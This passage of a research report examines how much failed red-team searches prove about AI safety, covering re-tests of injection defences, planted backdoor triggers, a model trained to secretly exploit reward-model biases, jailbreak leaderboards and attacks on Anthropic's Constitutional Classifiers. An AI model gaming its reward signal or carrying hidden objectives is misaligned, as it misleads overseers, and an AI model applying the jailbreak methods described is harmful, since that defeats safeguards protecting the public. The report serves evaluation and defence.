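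An estimate based on re-tests depends on which defences were chosen, and re-testers tend to pick ones they expect to break. Athalye and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking every eligible paper from one conference, although they left out two defences with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and dropped any they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported on every defence they chose, so they didn't hide any failures, but their thirteen are not a random sample.

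Nasr and colleagues wanted to cover a range of techniques, but they left out defences such as CaMeL, which make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't add a new action to the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the team's scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, but their exclusion means that the "twelve out of twelve" result doesn't cover every known design.

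Nicholas Carlini worked on all three studies, and Florian Tramèr on two. If only a few people can find these flaws, a null result from anyone else is very weak evidence that no flaw exists, and adversarial search looks more like a craft. The contest is evidence against that view, since its entrants were volunteers from the public and between them they broke every scenario. But it tested only prompt injections, and finding a flaw in an unfamiliar image defence probably takes more specialised knowledge.

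### Inputs that brute force had already found

Carlini and several colleagues had measured detection power directly two years earlier. In the experiments on abusive language, existing text attacks mostly failed on Vicuna, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built a set of puzzles known to have solutions.

Researchers took a piece of text from Wikipedia and put up to a million different short sequences in front of it, recording how the model continued each time. After the word "Barack", for example, a model nearly always writes "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably write a closing bracket. The researchers picked continuations that appeared about once in a million tries, then tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them. Every test had at least one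 solution, which the brute-force search had already found.

The ARCA attack solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and the GBDA attack solved 3.1%. When they could change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Enough random guesses would have worked better. If one random sequence in a million is a solution, a million random guesses will find one about 63% of the time.

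ARCA had looked much stronger on the same model in another test, where it made GPT-2 produce abusive text up to 84% of the time. An attack's detection power therefore depends on how rare the flaw is and how much of the input the attacker controls, so testers can't measure it once and use the result everywhere.

The experiment used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. Better attacks have since replaced ARCA and GBDA. The experiment also covered only flaws common enough for brute force to find. The researchers would have missed a flaw that only one sequence in a trillion triggers, so the test would not have included it.

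### Planted triggers and hidden objectives

Researchers can avoid that limit by planting a flaw themselves, because they then know it is there however rare it is. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers trained a language model to give particular harmful outputs in response to secret trigger phrases. Contestants received the model and the list of outputs, and had to recover the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries scored only about 0.16 for recall, which measures how much of the planted triggers they recovered. Randomly sampling sentences that resembled the example triggers did about as well.

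Contestants had much less trouble finding other inputs that produced the same outputs. The same search can therefore have high detection power for jailbreaks, where an attacker can use any input that works, but low detection power for a backdoor hidden by a supplier. The planted trigger is still unknown and may work in ways that the substitutes don't.

Planting a flaw can also leave clues. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find secret triggers that switched off the safety training in five versions of Llama 2. Some leading entrants compared the versions and looked for the tokens whose internal representations differed most, since those were likely to be part of a trigger. Someone searching a single model for a weakness that nobody planted can't use this shortcut.

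Anthropic has planted a flaw less specific than a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit invented biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias was that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Four teams who didn't know about this training then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

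Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could easily be due to chance or to differences in skill. Still, an outsider testing a commercial model is usually limited to prompts and replies too.

Later versions of the game replaced the human teams with AI agents, so an investigation can be repeated many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single investigation identified the hidden objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Another agent in the paper, designed to look broadly for odd behaviour, found seven of ten planted quirks.

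### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be harder to find than a natural one, because jailbreaks are often plentiful. Chen and colleagues found at least one for nearly every harmful request they tried on Llama-3-8B. A search that would miss a single secret phrase may still be good at finding one of the many rephrasings that jailbreak a model. The low scores in the Trojan Detection Challenge therefore probably underestimate how often searches find ordinary jailbreaks.

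Other differences make planted flaws easier to find. Investigators know or suspect there is something to look for, so they don't give up as soon as they might with a real product. The flaw's makers also had to be able to think of it and describe it, whereas the most worrying natural flaws may be ones nobody has imagined. And if the training data includes the material used to plant the flaw, investigators may discover the flaw by reading the data.

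How often searches succeed also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, includes models that learned the same kind of behaviour in different ways. Investigating agents did better on models that had learned it from invented documents than on models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. If success varies between two ways of planting a flaw, the success rate for either is an uncertain guide to how often searches find flaws that arise by accident.

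In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a recent hacking test on a simulated company network that it built with strong security and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

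Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that an accidental router misconfiguration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had built the network with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its security design. Breaking into a network is a different task from finding a jailbreak, but the network's makers didn't know about this flaw, unlike in most planted-flaw studies. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures were consistent with a secure network, but they turned out to be evidence only about that model.

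### Estimated miss rates

The miss rate is one minus the detection power. The figures below range from 0% to 100% because they concern different flaws, searchers and levels of access, so their average would not be meaningful. The most useful figure for judging a new test is the one with the most similar flaw and search.

| Search | What there was to find | Share missed | What the figure is worth |
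|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' tests of 34 published defences (Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues) | An attack that breaks the defence | 32 of 34 null results were wrong | A good reason to distrust published null results, but not a true miss rate, because designers seldom publish defences they have broken |
| One fixed template on GPT-5 Mini (Nasr and colleagues) | Injections in scenarios that an adaptive search broke | 100% | Strong evidence against relying on an old template, though a larger fixed set might do better |
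| One run of an adaptive search (Nasr and colleagues) | Injections in 29 scenarios that people broke | 31% | The best estimate for a recent search on realistic tasks, but from few and related scenarios |
| ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2 (Carlini and colleagues) | Inputs that brute force had found | 89% and 97% | Certain that solutions existed, but both attacks and the model are out of date |
| Best entries in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge | Planted trigger phrases | About 84% | Relevant to backdoors, and too pessimistic for ordinary jailbreaks |
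| Human teams with weights and training data (Marks and colleagues) | One hidden objective | 0 of 3 teams | Encouraging for developers' own audits, but based on one model |
| Human team with prompts and replies only (Marks and colleagues) | The same objective | 1 of 1 team | Too little data for an estimate |
| AI agent, single investigation and many combined (Bricken and colleagues) | The same objective | 87% and 58% | Repeatable, but for 2025 agents and one planted flaw |

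## What can be inferred statistically from finding nothing

Re-tests and planted flaws measure detection power by checking whether a search finds known flaws. Statistical methods instead use the failed attempts to estimate how common successes could be when a search has found none. They require no known flaws, but the estimate applies only to attempts like the ones the searcher made.

### The rule of three

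If n independent attempts each have the same unknown probability p of success, the chance that they all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 5%, 100 attempts would all fail only 0.6% of the time, so 100 failures are strong evidence that p is lower. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would make the run of failures less than 5% likely. The largest value they keep satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The upper bound is therefore approximately

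p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The bound is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. A bound of one in a million takes three million failures. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such searches would have found a success. The probability that this model's rate is below the bound also depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%.

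The attempts must also be random draws from the population the tester cares about. In Gray Swan's injection contest, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios. If each of those scenarios had about 320 attempts, the rule of three would put the success rate in each one below about 0.9%. But the contestants chose their own attempts, so the population that the 0.9% describes is unknown, and it doesn't include techniques that haven't been invented yet.

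A low rate may not be much comfort either. At 0.3%, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

### Counting species of behaviour

The rule of three uses only the number of failures. A software fuzzer records more than that, because even an input that doesn't crash the program shows some of what the program can do.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

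A longer paper from the same year, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), takes a replacement for that judgement from ecology. Ecologists who sample insects in a rainforest never catch every species, so they estimate what they have missed from the rare species they did catch. In Böhme's model of fuzzing, each test input is an individual insect, and its species is something the program does in response, such as following a particular path through the code. The probability that the next input belongs to a species nobody has seen yet is approximately

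f₁/n

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. This is the Good-Turing estimate. To see why it works, pick one of the n inputs at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a discovery if no other input belonged to its species, and the chance of that is f₁/n. The next input is in almost the same position.

The estimate also gives an upper bound on the risk of a first error. If inputs that expose an error are counted as their own species, and none has appeared yet, the first would be a new species. The chance that the next input exposes an error therefore can't be greater than the chance that it reveals any new species. For example, if a fuzzer has run a million inputs without a crash, and 20 paths have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input causes a first crash is at most 20 in a million.

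The rule of three gives a tighter bound here, of 3 in a million. Good-Turing is more useful for estimating the chance of a new bug when testers have already found some, or for estimating how much a longer run would help. If another 10 paths have appeared exactly twice, the standard formula for unseen species, f₁²/(2f₂), estimates that 20 paths remain unseen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen once and twice. Böhme's extrapolation formula then predicts that a second million inputs would cut the chance of discovering a new path from 20 to about 7 in a million.

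Böhme argues that species estimates can extrapolate from tested to untested software behaviour because they depend on how the inputs were sampled. They don't assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, just as an opinion poll doesn't require neighbours to vote alike. Some computer scientists had doubted that anyone could extrapolate in this way. Engineers can test a bridge at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between because steel responds smoothly, but changing one character of input can send a program down a different path.

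### Searches that learn and searches that overlap

The estimates assume that every input comes from the same distribution. That holds for a fuzzer that ignores the program's responses, but not for a guided one, which is supposed to get better at finding bugs as it runs. Its early failures may be weak evidence about its later performance. For example, the trained attacker that eventually bypassed Data Sentinel in Nasr and colleagues' tests scored uniformly low at first. Applying the rule of three to those early attempts would have given a bound that applied only to the attacker before it improved.

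The problem may be manageable in ordinary software. Böhme ran AFL, a guided fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the runs went on. Nobody has tested such estimates on guided attacks on language models, where it isn't clear what should count as a species.

Böhme lists two other limits, which also apply to language models. The estimates cover only bugs that the fuzzer could trigger, so if it can't simulate a low battery, they leave out any bug that appears in a phone app only when the battery is low. They also cover only failures that the tester's software detects.

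Ecologists have another method, capture-recapture, which estimates the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples. If they mark 100 fish, return them to the lake, and find 20 marked fish in a second catch of 100, they estimate that the lake holds 500. Two red teams could try the same calculation. If one team finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 30 × 20 / 10 = 60 flaws, of which the teams have together found 40.

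Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the 2017 reply to Herley and van Oorschot, rejects this calculation for fuzzing. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), he argues that it often isn't clear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that the method needs independent samples, which fuzzing doesn't provide.

Dependence between the teams' searches can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a model has 40 flaws that well-known techniques can find and 160 that they can't. If two teams use those techniques and each finds 30 of the easy flaws, they will have about 22 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 41 flaws, when the true total is 200. If the teams deliberately divide the work, their lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate, because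 it becomes zero divided by zero.

Spring goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited, partly because no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave. He writes that after 300 hours of fuzzing without a find, it is unclear what anyone should believe about how many remain. Böhme seems more optimistic because he estimates something different, the chance that one more input from the same fuzzer will find a vulnerability. That chance could be negligible even in a program with countless vulnerabilities, if each is rare enough. Böhme's figure is useful against an attacker with a similar fuzzer and budget, but Spring's pessimism is more relevant if the attacker can work out where to look.

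### Forecasting from prompts that almost worked

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the sentence to appear. Even a failed attempt then yields a probability, which is an advantage over testing ordinary software.

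The danger usually lies in the few most effective prompts, so the team forecast how effective the best prompt would be in a much larger set. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution. If it applies, the best score among n prompts rises in a straight line with ln n. The team fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it.

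Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the best one works once in 1,000 tries (−log₁₀ p = 3), and the prompt at the top 1% mark works once in 10,000 (−log₁₀ p = 4). Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% divided −log₁₀ p by 4/3. Dividing by 4/3 again gives 2.25 for the best of 10,000 prompts, and once more gives about 1.69 for the best of 100,000, a forecast success rate of about 2%.

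To test the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured the elicitation probabilities of a small sample of prompts and used them to forecast the highest probability in a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried.

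A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% counts as accurate if the truth is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still more useful here than the rule of three. With that rule, 900 failures put the average success rate below 0.33%, which would allow up to 300 successes in 90,000 attempts. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the data.

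Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although many other sentences would help an attacker just as much. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole responses and looked for a key term. They forecast whether the best prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues also point out that many prompts, each too weak to be worth keeping, can together make a harmful answer likely. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

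Hughes, Feng, Biroli and their colleagues forecast how many requests would eventually succeed if attempted repeatedly. Jones and colleagues forecast the strength of the best prompt, but their method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the attackers in their experiments were not adaptive. A developer could therefore use the method to estimate what a large number of ordinary users might come across by chance, but not to predict what a persistent attacker would achieve, which Jones and colleagues leave to later work.

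### A thousand random attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested leading models in a way that comes unusually close to random sampling. The test, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), uses 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are core strategies that can carry a harmful request on their own. The others add something to the prompt, change its encoding or format, or follow up on the reply. The 67 techniques make more than 10⁸ valid combinations, which the team calls variants.

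A program drew 1,000 variants at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. One experienced red-teamer then built another 500, also spread evenly, but chose freely what to combine with each strategy. The team tried all 1,500 in July 2026 on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a variant as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. A second round of 24 requests removed more.

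| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, more efficiently. Across the two models and five domains, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93.

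The random search also shows how a program might acquire some of that skill. Because it combined techniques without regard to their reputation, Timm and colleagues could measure how much each one raised or lowered the success rate. The five techniques the expert favoured most relative to random search all raised the success rate. Five the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. Someone with no experience could use those results to make many of the same choices.

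### What the thousand failures leave possible

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule of three puts the share of variants that are universal jailbreaks below 0.3%. In a pool of 10⁸, that still leaves room for about 300,000 of them. (The figure is approximate, since the sample gave each core strategy equal weight however many variants it has.)

The same arithmetic gives the search's detection power, which depends on how many working variants there are.

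| Working variants in a pool of 10⁸ | Chance that 1,000 random draws include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

The search was therefore very likely to expose a model as weak as Grok or Gemini, but if 10,000 variants had worked, it would probably have missed them all. If only one variant worked, the team would have had to test 95 million for a 95% chance of finding it.

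Many working variants can come from a single idea. Suppose a jailbreak needs a particular core strategy, a particular one of the 17 changes of encoding or format, and three particular additions, and works whatever else the prompt contains. If every random variant had one such change, and contained each addition half the time, about one variant in 3,100 would include the whole combination. A random sample of 1,000 variants would miss it 73% of the time, even though more than 30,000 variants in the pool would work. A red-teamer who suspected that those pieces would work together could try the combination in a minute.

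This makes the expert's failure informative, even though the rule of three doesn't strictly apply to hand-picked attacks. Treating the 500 attacks as random draws from what this expert would try gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the expert's success rate. If the expert were also 12 times as effective as random search on the stronger models, the upper bound on random search's success rate would fall to 0.05%, or 50,000 variants. But the factor of 12 comes from Grok, and experience gained on weak models may help less against strong ones.

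### A judge that misses successes

All these figures count only successes that the judge recognised. Timm and colleagues combined three automated ratings of each response, and had people label 600 responses to check the ratings. The combined judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

The team argues that successes missed by the judge don't change the comparison between models, since the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar. The miss rate for Claude and GPT is unknown, because the 200 labelled responses, which came from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, included no real successes.

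A miss rate of 23.6% matters because a variant had to score at least 75% to count. If the judge missed successes at that rate on every variant, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would have an expected score of only 69%, and it would reach the threshold on 72 requests about one time in six. A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected score of 75%. The 1,000 failures would then be evidence against nearly perfect jailbreaks, but hardly any evidence against those that work on 75% or 80% of requests.

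In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even a perfect jailbreak would have an expected score of 67%. This could help explain why neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both models were jailbroken in every other domain. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the expert-guided search found ten on the older Grok 4.3, which shows that the threshold could be reached. Both newer models also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before generating any text, which suggests unusually strong filters in that domain.

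The effect of the judge's errors is uncertain because the team chose the Grok and Gemini responses for labelling so that the judge had marked about half of them as successes. The judge's miss rate for a strong jailbreak could be higher or lower than in that mixture. Labelling a sample of responses from variants that narrowly failed would give a better estimate of how many the judge wrongly rejected.

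### Whether an attacker must spend $14,200

Timm and colleagues also express robustness as a price. They imagine an attacker who draws variants at random, tests each on eight requests, and runs a longer test of 103 requests on any that look promising. The expected cost is roughly

price per test × tests per variant × variants tried

with a correction for variants that are nearly the same. Where a search found no universal jailbreak, the expected number in the sample would be zero and the cost infinite, so the team replaces zero with three, as in the rule of three. The attacker then has to try about 1,000/3, or 333, variants. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the report gives a cost of more than $14,200 in every domain, and says with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

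The same figure, $14,200, appears in all twelve cases where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. It also appears for a "blind" attacker, who skips the short test and runs 103 requests on every variant. The formula alone can't produce this pattern, because it uses each model's own prices and because the blind attacker runs about 13 times as many requests per variant when almost nothing passes the short test. If $14,200 were right for the attacker who uses the short test, the blind attacker's figure should be about $183,000, and if it were right for the blind attacker, the other figure should be about $1,100.

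The most likely explanation is that the team calculated one ceiling and applied it to every empty result. A check in the report's appendix supports this. When the team varied the length of the short test from no requests to 30, the ceiling stayed between $13,900 and $14,200, although under the formula, a test of 30 requests should cost about 30 times as much as a test of one. Timm and colleagues don't explain the repeated figure. It is safest to read the figure as "none found" rather than as a price estimated separately for each model.

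Even a correct figure of this kind would be a bound on the expected cost, which is an average over many attackers. If working variants were exactly as common as the rule of three allows, 63% of attackers would spend less than the average to find one, and about 10% would spend less than a tenth of it. So it is wrong to say that an individual attacker must pay at least $14,200.

Prices based on jailbreaks that were actually found also depend on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which is the average spent per jailbreak found. The formula for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak gives $206. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested", but $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal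 in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology. The ranking of the models is much more stable than the prices, and didn't change under any of the settings the team tried.

The cost bound applies only to an attacker who searches as FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues excluded all adaptive attacks because running such a search against each model would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The announcement also says that the result "is not a certificate of safety". The 1,000 failed fixed attacks can't show whether an adaptive attacker would spend more than $14,200 or much less.

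An attacker also may not need a universal jailbreak, since one useful answer could be enough. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from its public contests to measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests related to chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 1.4% rate would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts.

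## Released systems and the safety arguments that rest on their testing

Companies release models partly because searches like FAR.AI's have found nothing, or nothing the companies consider bad enough to prevent release. Following one safeguard through several versions helps show how well such null results hold up. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because the company has published how long people attacked each version and what they found.

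### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

A Constitutional Classifier is a language model that screens another model's prompts or answers. Its developers write a list of rules, called the constitution, which might permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. They have a language model write many examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, and train the classifier on them. In the original design, one classifier read the user's prompt, and a second read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

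*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Nobody succeeded, and when the team required about as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no participant got answers to more than six questions.

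The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but someone attacking a product with the same error would still get the answer.

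The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. According to Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and needed 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. Anthropic then gave the public a week in February 2025 to try to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons.

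The demo had 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer and rework the prompt for some other questions.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours on the prototype and one in 3,700 hours on the demo. If universal jailbreaks turned up on average once every 3,700 hours, and every hour had the same chance of success, a 4,720-hour test would still find none 28% of the time. The prototype may therefore have been stronger than the demo system, or its testers may have been unlucky.

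Total hours can also make a search sound deeper than it was. The demo's 3,700 hours average about 11 per participant, although a few people probably spent far more. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours to develop, hundreds of people who each give up after a day or two won't find it.

In some ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could have updated them or investigated users who kept triggering them. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions (10% for one question), though Anthropic found that only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second try.

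### The January 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, retested the older design and compared it with three newer ones. The main change was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, since an answer that looks harmless on its own may be plainly harmful in context. To save compute, the later designs ran a lightweight check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. In the production version, the first check uses the guarded model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute.

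The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
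| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version of the safeguard needed about a fortieth of the compute of the single combined classifier, and it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours.

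The evidence that the newest design is harder to break is weaker. If the oldest and newest designs were equally vulnerable, a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time, because the newest received far fewer queries. The failure to find a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. At the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,736 hours 63% of the time. These comparisons are also rough because the designs guarded different Claude models and the questions and payments changed.

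According to a footnote, bounty participants sent the two-stage version 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had therefore missed an existing flaw, and the production version's null result comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many queries.

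The result also depends on what counts as universal. Cunningham and colleagues could report no universal jailbreak because they required all eight questions to be answered. The production version's one high-risk vulnerability, at six out of eight, would meet FAR.AI's threshold of 75% of the requests in a domain, though the two teams judged answers differently.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that broke Constitutional Classifiers and cost about $330 in queries. The attack came after months of research and used accounts exempt from bans. It was tested on the classifiers in use in November 2025, so the result doesn't show whether the January successor would have resisted it.

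Some of the jailbreaks that got past the older classifiers made the model much less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They did not find this reassuring, because the difference between the two jailbreaks suggested that attackers could find others that reduced accuracy less.

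### Fable 5 and the argument over severity

Anthropic's later releases put much more weight on the safeguards. On 9 June 2026, it launched one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". Fable 5 differed mainly in that queries on some topics went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If the safeguards failed, the public would have access to the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for the small group.

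Two days later, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers prompted the controls. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability).

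Anthropic accepted that the jailbreak worked but said it hadn't exposed any cyber capability unique to a Mythos-level model. Counting successful jailbreaks can't settle that disagreement. Someone also has to work out what an attacker could do with the model's answer, and whether a weaker model or an ordinary search engine would have helped as much.

The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The figure is good evidence that the company had fixed the reported problem. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would stop a new attack, as Nasr and colleagues showed when they re-tested other defences that had been checked only against known techniques.

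Anthropic also said that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is stronger evidence than a company's own, but readers can't tell from that phrase how long the researchers searched or which attacks they tried. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which includes a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. According to Poireault, Anthropic also opened a programme through which researchers can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

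The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the release document that describes the model's testing, states that the company had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This claim is narrower than saying that nobody could jailbreak the model. Franco's tests with HackAgent confirmed 1,282 harmful replies from Fable 5.1. Both results can be true if neither those replies nor the methods behind them reached critical severity.

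The rules also changed between the two versions. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards restricted, so some of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 with a jailbreak might be permitted use of Fable 5.1. The change may be reasonable, since defenders need to find vulnerabilities in their own code. But allowing requests that used to require a jailbreak can lower the jailbreak count, so the counts for two versions are comparable only if both forbid the same requests.

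Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users.

Other public claims are hard to reconcile. In July 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a jailbreak for all the leading models. Days later, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each been broken for under $300.

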